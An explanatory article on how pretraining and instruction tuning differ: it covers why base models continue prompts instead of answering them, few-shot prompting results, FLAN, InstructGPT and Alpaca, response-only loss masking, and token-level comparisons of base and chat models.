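# Instruction tuning and next-token pretraining: why a language model can have an ability and still not follow an instruction

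## What do pretraining and instruction tuning each teach a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every fragment that could come next. Developers turn these networks into assistants such as ChatGPT in two broad stages. In pretraining, they first adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the text in a very large collection of documents. This produces a base model. In instruction tuning, they then train the base model on a far smaller collection of requests paired with good responses, which makes it an instruction-tuned model.

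Base models and instruction-tuned models behave differently even on questions that both can answer. A base model can often solve a problem, but when asked for the solution it may write more problems of the same kind or produce unrelated text. Instruction tuning mostly fixes this. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced one of the first commercial instruction-tuned models, describes the tuning as a process that "unlocks" abilities the base model already had, since it used less than 2 percent of the compute and data of pretraining. The accuracy of that description affects what we can conclude when a model fails a test.

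### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters, merges the most frequent pair of neighbors in a large sample of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives a typical size of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A common word gets its own token, while a rare one is split into several.

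For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the model gives at each position a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, conditional on the tokens before it. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after the first five words, that token adds 0.22 to the sum, compared with 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. A network that spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens would add about 11.5 for every token. Training calculates how the loss changes with each weight, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

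The formula treats every token in a document the same, whether it belongs to a question or an answer, and regardless of who wrote it or why. To predict tokens well, a model still has to learn grammar, facts, some arithmetic, and the layout of many kinds of document. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model can learn the format of question answering from web forum text, and that some websites are lists of trivia questions with their answers.

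To generate text, software draws one token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result. This repeats until the software draws an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a text, or the text fills the context window, the most text the model can process at once. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can give different outputs even though the model's probabilities for any given text stay fixed.

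### Steering a base model with examples

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) compares how a base model and an instruction-tuned model respond to "What is the capital of France?" The base model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and then Italy, while the instruction-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris.

Lambert also prints how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base and Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model wrote "George W. Bush" and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organizations, a deadline in a gambling law and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both outputs contain the right answer and differ only in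 what follows it, so this pair shows no difference in knowledge.

Users of base models can get around the problem by writing a prompt whose natural continuation is the answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made this the standard way to use GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion weights. In few-shot prompting, the user puts several worked examples into the prompt, such as English sentences each followed by a French translation, and then adds a final English sentence without a translation. GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens usually had room for 10 to 100 examples. One-shot prompting uses a single example, and zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction in plain language. None of these methods changes the model's weights.

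On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent zero-shot, 68.0 percent with one example and 71.2 percent with many. The seven-point gain came from the prompt alone, so the zero-shot score understated what the model could do. Brown and colleagues leave open whether the examples teach the model a task on the spot or help it recognize one from pretraining. They also point out that an instruction without examples can be unfairly hard even for a person. Someone asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" may not know which columns to include.

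### Supervised fine-tuning and the chat template

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. The developer collects requests and responses worth imitating, joins each pair into one text, and continues training with the same next-token loss as in pretraining, usually computed only on the response.

A chat template gives the joined text a fixed layout that shows where the user's part ends and the model's part begins. In a common template that Lambert describes, the string for the question about France begins with a beginning-of-sequence token, followed by a marker that opens a turn, the word "user", a line break, the question, and a marker that closes the turn. The next turn has the same layout, with "assistant" in place of "user" and "The capital of France is Paris." in place of the question. The closing marker at the end doubles as the end-of-sequence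 token. When a person uses the finished model, software supplies everything up to the line break after "assistant", and the model generates text until it produces the closing marker. Many templates also allow a system turn at the top, where a developer can put standing instructions or the date.

A small exercise in Lambert's book shows the transition. The reader fine-tunes a base model with about a billion weights on No Robots, a set of roughly 10,000 human-written responses, and prints the model's output for the same prompts every 50 steps. At first the output rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the template's markers. Several hundred steps later, the answers are short and the model ends each one with the end-of-sequence token.

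Most developers follow SFT with preference training, which trains the model to favor the kind of response that people or other models judge to be the better of two. Many then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and the training reinforces the attempts that pass. Both methods score whole responses, whereas SFT trains the model to imitate a fixed text token by token.

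### From FLAN to Alpaca

With few-shot prompting, users had to find examples for every new task. In 2021, two groups tried to remove this need by tuning models on many tasks at once.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, started with a base model of 137 billion weights and 62 existing datasets, covering tasks from translation to sentiment classification. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that phrased the task as an instruction. They grouped the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and held out whole clusters for testing, so a model tested on entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) had seen no entailment data in tuning. The tuned model, FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and improved substantially on its own base model. Tuning took 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million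 tokens, roughly one ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion tokens in the pretraining data.

Wei and colleagues tested whether practice on many tasks would have the same effect without instructions. They tuned one model on bare inputs and outputs and another on inputs labeled only with the task and dataset name. Both did substantially worse on the held-out tasks than the model tuned with instructions. The first model saw instructions for the first time during the test, which may explain part of its deficit. But the second still fell short when it was tested with dataset names, as in its training, instead of instructions.

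Instruction tuning helped FLAN on only three of seven tasks that took the form of an unfinished sentence or paragraph. An instruction adds little when the task already looks like next-token prediction. Tuning raised scores on unseen tasks for the models with 68 and 137 billion weights, but lowered them for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that the tuning tasks may have used up the small models' capacity.

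Sanh and colleagues got gains with T0, an 11-billion-weight model much smaller than FLAN's largest. T0 also has a different architecture, in which one part of the network reads the input and another writes the output. Like FLAN, it was tested on whole types of task held out of its tuning. T0 improved on its untuned starting point on all the held-out datasets, and it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 of them at about a sixteenth of the size. Its size falls between those where tuning hurt FLAN and those where it helped, so the results are consistent, and they show that a model can benefit with far fewer than 100 billion weights. T0 also trained on more varied prompts, written by 36 contributors, and using more wordings per dataset made its scores less sensitive to how a tester phrased the prompt.

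Academic datasets were a poor match for what customers typed. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, on a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might well begin writing similar phrases. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, sorted prompts from OpenAI's customers and found that 45.6 percent asked for open-ended writing. Classification and questions about a supplied passage, both staples of academic datasets, made up about 6 percent. Their answer was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that went through three steps:

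1. SFT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, with a team of 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank outputs.
2. Training a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a person would prefer, on rankings for 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning against that reward model on 31,000 further prompts.

Human judges preferred the outputs of even a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. In comparisons with OpenAI's own SFT model, GPT-3 won 29.8 percent when tuned on the FLAN data and 26.8 percent when tuned on the T0 data, while InstructGPT won 73.4 percent. The test prompts came from the same kind of customer as the training prompts, which favors InstructGPT. But judges who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as judges who had.

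In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) replaced InstructGPT's paid workforce with another model. They started from 175 instructions with human-written responses, used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more pairs for under 500 dollars, and tuned Meta's 7-billion-weight LLaMA on them in three hours for under 100 dollars. In a blind comparison on single requests, judged by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The researchers also noticed that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003, so the near-tie is better evidence of similar style than of equal knowledge.

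### A training pipeline in 2026

Developers now commonly add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and SFT. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any intermediate phase shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. The data shift from general web text toward selected material such as code, mathematics and scientific writing. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, also falls from a plateau to nearly zero. Many teams also use the stage to lengthen the context window, according to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025). The data often include some text in instruction format, as in the late pretraining of the model described in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), so a recent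 base model may have been trained on many instructions before instruction tuning.

Training after pretraining varies by developer. Lambert describes the Tülu 3 recipe as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs, and a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The model report *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes nine passes over the SFT data and then only 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Some of the largest projects train a separate specialist model for each domain, then train one final model to reproduce their behavior.

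Reinforcement learning can also take far more computing than the tuning of 2022 did. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, it took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and Lambert expects that share to keep growing. "Instruction-tuned" can therefore mean anything from a few hours of SFT to weeks of reinforcement learning. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant measures the combined effect of all the stages between them. To isolate the effect of SFT, researchers need the model from just before and just after that stage, and few companies release both. Fully open projects such as *Olmo 3* (2025), which publishes its models along with the steps that led to them, make the comparison possible.

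### Four common benchmarks

Research on base and instruction-tuned models leans on a handful of standard tests:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems in words, each with a single numerical answer.
- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.
- AlpacaEval has a language model judge pairs of responses and reports a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the tested model's response.
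- MMLU asks multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

A tester can score a model on MMLU without having it write anything, by checking whether it gives the correct letter a higher probability than the other letters. Lambert notes that this method is more common for base models, which lack the question-and-answer format. Testers usually let instruction-tuned models write a response, then use software to look for the right answer in it.

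## Why does a base model continue an instruction instead of carrying it out?

A base model predicts what text would come next in a document, and many documents contain instructions that nobody carries out. OpenAI gave GPT-3 the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 wrote four more requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, all for a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction if the prompt comes from a list of exercises, which it could. Given the same prompt, InstructGPT began to explain that people went to the moon.

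### Guessing the kind of document

On the web, a request like this one might appear in a list of similar requests, on an exam paper, at the top of a forum thread full of jokes, or on a page that goes on to answer it. GPT-3's training data probably included all of these, since filtered web pages made up 60 percent of its training mix. A person can look at the page's title and layout, but the model has only the tokens in the prompt, so it has to divide its probability among the continuations that different kinds of document would have.

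Brown and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to generate news stories with GPT-3. When they gave the model a plausible first sentence for an article, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and continued with replies and follow-up tweets. When they put three earlier news articles into the prompt, followed by the title and subtitle of a new one, GPT-3 reliably wrote a short article.

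We can write the chance of a correct answer as a sum over kinds of document:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid \text{text})\, P(\text{answer} \mid d, \text{text})$$

Here "text" is the prompt and $d$ is a kind of document. The weight of that kind of document, $P(d \mid \text{text})$, is its probability given the prompt. $P(\text{answer} \mid d, \text{text})$ is how often a correct answer would follow if the prompt came from that kind of document.

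Suppose, with invented numbers, that pages with answers have a weight of 0.2, that the model is right on 90 percent of them, and that other kinds of document contain no answers. A correct answer then appears 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 percent of the time. If the user adds worked examples to the prompt and they raise the weight to 0.95, a correct answer appears 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5 percent of the time. The score has more than quadrupled, while the model's ability to answer has stayed at 90 percent.

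Worked examples raise the weight because questions with answers beside them are more common on answered pages than elsewhere. In the invented case, the odds that the text comes from an answered page start at 1 to 4 and have to reach 19 to 1, a 76-fold increase. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds by how many times more likely it is to appear on an answered page than on other pages. If that factor is a little over four, three examples are enough.

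The 18 percent also assumes that software samples tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. Many tests instead use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Because answered pages have a weight of only 0.2, another continuation can be more probable, and the model may never produce an answer that it would give in 18 percent of random draws.

A weaker model could get the same score. If answered pages had a weight of 0.6 and the model were right on only 30 percent of them, it would also give a correct answer 18 percent of the time. The instruction-following confound arises because a tester who sees only the score cannot tell the weaker model from the stronger one.

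### What the sum leaves out

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) formalize this account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that every document has a hidden "concept" that shapes the whole text. Short biographies, for instance, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. When a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

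The prompt differs from ordinary text, since a biography of Einstein would not jump to Gandhi after one fact. Xie and colleagues prove that the predictions still settle on the right concept as the number of examples grows, if each example carries enough information about the concept to outweigh the unnatural transitions between examples. The proof assumes that the model fits its pretraining data exactly and that the data come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes from step to step and determines which tokens are likely. Small networks trained on synthetic data of this kind learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples.

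*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) treats pretraining text as a mixture of many hidden tasks and shows that examples in the prompt reveal which of the tasks the model has already learned is relevant.

The sum is a rule of probability. It holds for any way of sorting documents into types and for any system that predicts text, so no experiment could refute it. It describes the model's predictions and does not imply that the network stores a list of document types or adds anything up. An experiment could refute the further claim that examples work mainly by changing the weights of the document types and leave the accuracy within each type unchanged.

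Even supporters of that claim explain little about how a network would do this. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) lists as open problems how a model gets its concepts from the pretraining data and how it uses examples to pick out the relevant one. Xie and colleagues found that larger networks learned better from examples than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. Their theory cannot explain this because it covers only the distribution of the text, not the network that predicts it.

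### Typical failures

Ouyang and colleagues print several outputs from the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. They chose the prompts to illustrate particular behaviors but did not select among the outputs, so the examples are genuine but say little about how common each failure is. Together with other reports, they show five patterns:

- The model continues the request. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story requests in French. One asked for a story about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time.
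- It turns the question into an exercise. Given a short Python function and asked about the purpose of a list in it, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, lettered A to D, and stopped without choosing one.
- It adds new questions. Asked "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?", GPT-3 wrote "What can you learn from socks?", answered that, and then asked and answered a question about the flavor of the awakened mind.
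- It repeats itself. In a blog post about his work on instruction following, Hewitt reports that base models often write a reasonable first sentence and then produce variations on it. They also tend to copy the markers of the chat template.
- It does not stop. Hewitt found that the end-of-sequence token rarely becomes the most probable one early enough. In a discussion opened by rpglover64 (2023), *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*, a commenter called Jozdien put a question to GPT-3 with the labels "Q" and "A" around it. GPT-3 answered, but after a few lines it began to repeat itself and make up further questions.

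The document-type account fits most of these well. Few lists of requests, exam papers or pages of questions and answers end after one short answer, so a good predictor should rarely end there either. The account fits repetition less well, because people seldom write the same sentence five times with small changes. A perfect predictor of human text would seldom do so, which suggests that errors in the model's predictions, or greedy decoding, cause much of the repetition.

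GPT-3 answered the question about the Python function about half the time. The prompt and the weights were the same in every attempt, so the failures cannot show that it was unable to answer. The right response is not necessarily far down the model's ranking either, even though text that is not a response ranks above it. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that base models already tend to rank the right response above responses to other requests.

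A wrong answer is harder to interpret. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 wrote that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in because a pumpkin is a strong magnet. The reply has the form of an answer, so GPT-3 may have lacked the knowledge, but it may also have been imitating documents that answer questions with jokes or nonsense. Ouyang and colleagues warn that samples like this one do not fully reflect GPT-3's ability to answer, because nobody had prompted it into a question-answering mode.

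### GPT-3 with and without examples

If a base model fails to carry out instructions mainly because of the kind of document it takes the prompt to be, examples in the prompt should help most where the prompt alone leaves the task unclear. In 2020, Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with no examples, one example and many examples. The first four tests below use ordinary text, and the last two use artificial puzzles. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

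| Test | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Natural Questions (detailed facts) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Removing characters inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a reversed word | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

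Examples nearly tripled the score on WebQuestions but added only seven points on TriviaQA. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unusual for GPT-3. Some of the gain may therefore come from examples showing what form the answer should take, such as a bare name instead of a sentence. Judged by the first column alone, GPT-3 would seem to know only about a third of the WebQuestions answers it could produce when given examples.

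LAMBADA is the clearest example of this ambiguity. The correct ending is always a single word, but nothing in the passage indicates this, so a language model also gives probability to words that would begin a longer continuation. Brown and colleagues rewrote the task as a sentence with a blank, followed by an arrow and the missing word. Many examples in this format raised the score by ten points, but a single example lowered it, perhaps because models need several examples to recognize an unfamiliar pattern. The format also lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 percent.

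GPT-3's results on the puzzles count against the strictest form of the document-type account. Without examples, the model could rarely remove random punctuation and spaces from inside a word, but with examples it solved two thirds of the cases. Brown and colleagues think the model learns such tasks from the prompt, because the puzzles are too artificial to have appeared often in pretraining, though they could not confirm this. If so, examples can make the model more accurate within a document type as well as increase the weight it gives that type.

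Making the task clearer does not help, however, when the model has no usable ability. GPT-3 restored fewer than 1% of reversed words correctly, even after a hundred examples had made the task about as clear as it can be.

### The same model on two kinds of test

Comparing a base model with its chat version also shows the gap between having an ability and following a request. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) report that the base version of Meta's Llama-2-7B averaged 49.32 across 18 conventional language tasks, while the chat version averaged 49.15. On AlpacaEval 1.0, the base model won 0.01 percent of its comparisons and the chat model won 79.04 percent.

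How testers score the conventional tasks explains much of the difference. On many of them, including MMLU, the model only has to rank a fixed set of answers. For several tests, testers also put worked examples in the prompt: 8 for GSM8K, 10 for two tests of everyday knowledge, and 25 for a set of school science questions.

In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the model must write its own answer without being given any examples. But the scoring software cuts off the output at the first "Q" or blank line, then looks for the answer after the words "the answer is". If a base model answers and then starts inventing new questions, the software discards the extra text.

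AlpacaEval provides none of this help. The model has to write a full response, which GPT-4 compares with one from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. If the model writes a list of further requests instead, it loses the comparison, even if it has the ability to answer correctly. In terms of the sum, AlpacaEval measures the combined effect of both factors, whereas the conventional tests measure accuracy, because they make the right kind of document either nearly certain or unnecessary.

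Some scores changed with tuning, even though the averages were nearly equal. The chat model scored 5.6 points lower on commonsense reasoning and 9.8 points higher on a group of tests for safety and helpfulness. The multilingual results are hard to interpret because they include a measure of translation errors, on which a lower score is better.

The size of the gap on AlpacaEval also depends on the opponent. In a later version of the test, which compares models against GPT-4, the chat model's win rate was only 6.48 percent. Hewitt and colleagues compared the same base model with a tuned version of itself, and the base model's length-adjusted win rate was 2.4 percent, which is higher than 0.01 percent but still very low.

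The chat model had gone through preference training as well as SFT, so the contrast does not show what SFT does alone. For a better comparison, Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on 1,030 examples without preference training. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 1.0 rose to 33.06 percent, while its average on the conventional tasks fell slightly, to 48.79. SFT alone therefore produced a large part of the gap, and the chat model's other training and much larger dataset account for the rest.

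Human judges reached a similar conclusion about GPT-3 in 2022. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which has the same number of weights, in 85 percent of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues put a few-shot prompt before each request to GPT-3, the figure fell to 71 percent. The examples therefore narrowed the gap between the two models, but by less than half.

Judges preferred the small InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion weights, to the full GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt. This preference doesn't show that the small model was more capable. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, a base model with 13 billion weights got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time, while the full GPT-3 got at least 98.9 percent right. Judges rate the response, and a simple explanation of the moon landing is more useful than four new requests, even if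 the model that wrote the requests knows more about the landing.

### Newer base models

Some later base models answer a bare question much more readily than GPT-3 and Llama 2 do. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics questions to several base models. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each output tried to answer the question, correctly or not, or merely continued the text.

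Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every question without a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often, which led Liu and colleagues to call it a nearly pure base model. The DeepSeek and Llama models all answered more often when the researchers put the question in a template describing a conversation between a user and an assistant.

For Qwen2.5, templates made things worse. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored as follows with the same weights each time:

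| Prompt | Percent correct |
|---|---|
| Bare question | 69.0 |
| Four worked examples | 61.6 |
| Qwen's own mathematics template | 50.6 |
| Template from DeepSeek's R1 project | 0.0 |

The last score alone would suggest that the model could not do any competition mathematics. The order of the scores also reverses the pattern for GPT-3, which did better with examples than without. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained the model on questions joined directly to their answers. If so, a question by itself would be a strong sign that an answer comes next, and any text added around it would make the prompt less like the pretraining data.

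*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) gives a similar explanation. According to Qwen's technical report, the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 included question-and-answer pairs written by instruction-tuned Qwen2 models. Qwen2.5 base models could follow an instruction to put the letter of a multiple-choice answer in a box. Llama 3 base models answered so inconsistently that the same reinforcement learning method, which needs no answer key, failed on them.

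Both groups offer this explanation as a hypothesis, but it fits the document-type account, under which a model should answer bare questions if answers usually followed such questions in its training text.

Mid-training can also change a base model's behavior quickly. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, followed OLMo-2-1124-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, through pretraining and mid-training. The model solved 2.5 percent of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems at the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, and 13.5 percent after only 5 billion tokens of mid-training on a mixture that included task-focused data. The new data may have made the question-and-answer format more familiar, improved the model's arithmetic, or both, and the score alone does not separate these effects.

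Mao and colleagues also compared two OLMo checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Both solved 3.5 percent of the problems when prompted. After the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, one reached 8.5 percent and the other 55 percent in their best runs.

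## How does a loss on the response alone change the model?

Most developers compute the SFT loss only on the response. This method, called prompt masking, sets the loss on every prompt token to zero. The model still receives the request as input, but it is not directly trained to write requests.

### One training step

Suppose a training example pairs the request "What is the capital of France?" with the response "The capital of France is Paris." A training step then has five parts:

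1. Software joins the request and response in the chat template.
2. The network processes the whole sequence in one pass and predicts the next token at every position.
3. Software calculates the loss for each token and sets it to zero for the tokens of the prompt.
4. It averages the remaining losses over the response tokens.
5. It adjusts the weights to lower this average, as in pretraining.

When the model predicts "Paris", the words before that position come from the training example, even if the model would have written different ones. The model doesn't generate any text during this step.

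For a prompt $x$ and a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the masked loss is:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In practice, a training step covers many examples. *CODEBLOCK* (2026), which describes a method for fine-tuning on code, averages the loss over all the counted tokens in the step, so a response of 500 tokens has 50 times the weight of a response of 10.

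Developers differ slightly in which tokens they include in the loss. For the Alpaca data, *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) masks the instruction and the template's fixed wording, and computes the loss on the response and the end-of-text marker after it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also includes the header that opens the assistant's turn. Both include the closing marker, because without it the model would get no direct training in when to stop.

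Moving the mask can train a model to play the user instead of the assistant. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained a model to imitate users by taking logs of conversations between people and an assistant and computing the loss only on the people's turns and the markers that end them.

### What the mask removes

The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first part times the probability of the second part given the first. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

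$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

Without masking, the loss trains the model on both the log probability of the request and the log probability of the response given the request. The model improves on the first by learning what people ask for and how they phrase it. GPT-3 already did this well enough that, when given one request about the moon landing, it produced four similar requests. Masking removes the first term from the loss and keeps the second.

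The request still affects training through attention, which lets the network use information from earlier positions in the text. At every position, the network computes a set of numbers that represent the text so far. When it predicts "Paris", it uses the numbers it computed at "capital" and "France". The loss on "Paris" therefore depends on those numbers, and training adjusts the weights that produced them, so SFT can change how the model represents a request without training it to write requests.

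When the loss covers only the response, the model is no longer trained to predict "France" after "What is the capital of". The prediction made at the last token of the prompt still counts in full, because its target is the first token of the response.

*Post-Reasoning* (2026) shows that training can improve a model's answers even when the loss doesn't cover them. The researchers trained models to give an answer and then justify it, with the loss on either both parts or only the justification. Putting the loss only on the justification gave more accurate answers in all nine combinations of three models and three tests, by between 0.8 and 4.2 percentage points.

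### Where the loss is largest

A token's loss is large only where the base model gave that token a low probability. The following probabilities for the response about France are invented, but they follow the pattern of a base model that has learned the answer but is unlikely to respond with it. The last column shows the size of the gradient, which is how strongly training pushes on the model's output at that position.

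| Token | Probability | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| capital | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| of | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| France | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Paris | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| closing marker | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |

The values in the gradient column follow from how the network computes probabilities: it gives every token in the vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the correct token has probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to its score has size $1 - p$. Training raises that score and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. At the first position, the scores that fall most are those of the tokens the base model favored, such as the start of another question.

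The opening word and the closing marker account for 87 percent of the loss in this example, while "Paris", the only word that answers the question, accounts for about 1 percent. Training therefore most strongly affects whether the model starts an answer and when it stops. In a longer response, it would also affect layout, such as the start of a numbered list, wherever the base model predicted something else.

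This depends on the base model already giving the right answer a high probability. If it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.01, that word would have a loss of 4.61 and the largest gradient in the table. The loss is computed the same way for style and content. Most of it comes from style when the base model would already have predicted the facts and reasoning in the responses.

The sources of the loss also change during training. Once the model gives "The" a probability of 0.9, the opening adds little to the loss, and a larger share of the remaining loss comes from the particular wording of the training responses. If training continues on the same examples, the model can start to memorize them.

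### Effects on other tokens

The table shows each token separately, but the same weights produce every prediction. An adjustment that makes "The" more likely after one question also changes predictions elsewhere, including in text the loss didn't cover. Adjustments from different tokens can also cancel or add up. If half of the training responses to similar questions begin with "The" and half with "Sure", their large gradients partly cancel. Small gradients that point in the same direction at thousands of tokens can have a larger total effect.

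Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues measured some of these side effects in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025). They compared three base models with versions tuned on the Tülu 2 dataset with a masked loss, and calculated the average log probability per token of the training prompts and responses. The prompts became less likely after tuning, even though the loss excluded their tokens. The responses stayed about as likely as before, except in one of the three models.

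The average loss on the responses hardly moved, even though those were the tokens the training loss covered. A model can change its behavior a great deal with little effect on this average. If training lowers the loss by 3 on each of the first and last tokens of a 200-token response, the average falls by only 0.03.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that after instruction tuning and the stages that follow it, a model's preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones also shaped its predictions of what the user would write. The preference was small or close to zero in base models. Narrow fine-tuning could shift it even when the loss excluded the user's turns. Masking those turns therefore doesn't confine the resulting changes to the assistant's part of the conversation.

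### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

If training mostly changes openings, layout and stopping, a tuned model should agree with its base model on most other tokens. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested this with Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They gave the chat model 1,000 prompts and had it respond by choosing its most probable token at each step. At each position in a response, they gave the base model the prompt and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token that the chat model had chosen.

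The base model ranked that token first at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. Lin and colleagues call the remaining 7.8 percent "shifted". They also compared Llama-2-7B with Vicuna, and Mistral-7B with Mistral-Instruct. Both of these tuned models had gone through SFT but no reinforcement learning. The share of shifted positions was similarly low in all three pairs, so the agreement is not specific to one kind of tuning.

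Words at the shifted positions often organized the response or made it polite, such as "However", "Here", "Thank" and "Remember". Others belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". In a response about a dog breed, the base model's first choices included the name "Chihuahua" and most of the details about its weight and length. The two models also agreed more as the response went on. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choice was on average among the base model's top five. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise reports that disagreement between a base model and its instruction-tuned version falls as the response gets longer and then stays low.

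These results fit the worked example well, because the two models differ most at the start of a response and on words that set its form, where a base model's loss should be highest. Lin and colleagues also conclude that the knowledge in the responses comes mostly from the base model. They support this with a prompting method that gets assistant-like responses from base models without tuning.

The 77.7 percent figure does not show that the base model would write similar responses on its own, because the test never had it write one. The chat model's responses averaged 247 words. Even at one token per word, the base model would have ranked a different token first about 55 times in an average response, and each time the test continued with the chat model's token instead. Writing on its own, the base model might have started a list of questions at the first of those points.

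Counting shifted tokens also treats every token as equally important. Suppose tuning changes the start of a response from "Sure" to "I cannot". The rest of the response may then be a refusal, which the base model may also predict given that opening. The count would include only one or two shifted tokens, even though the content of the whole response had changed.

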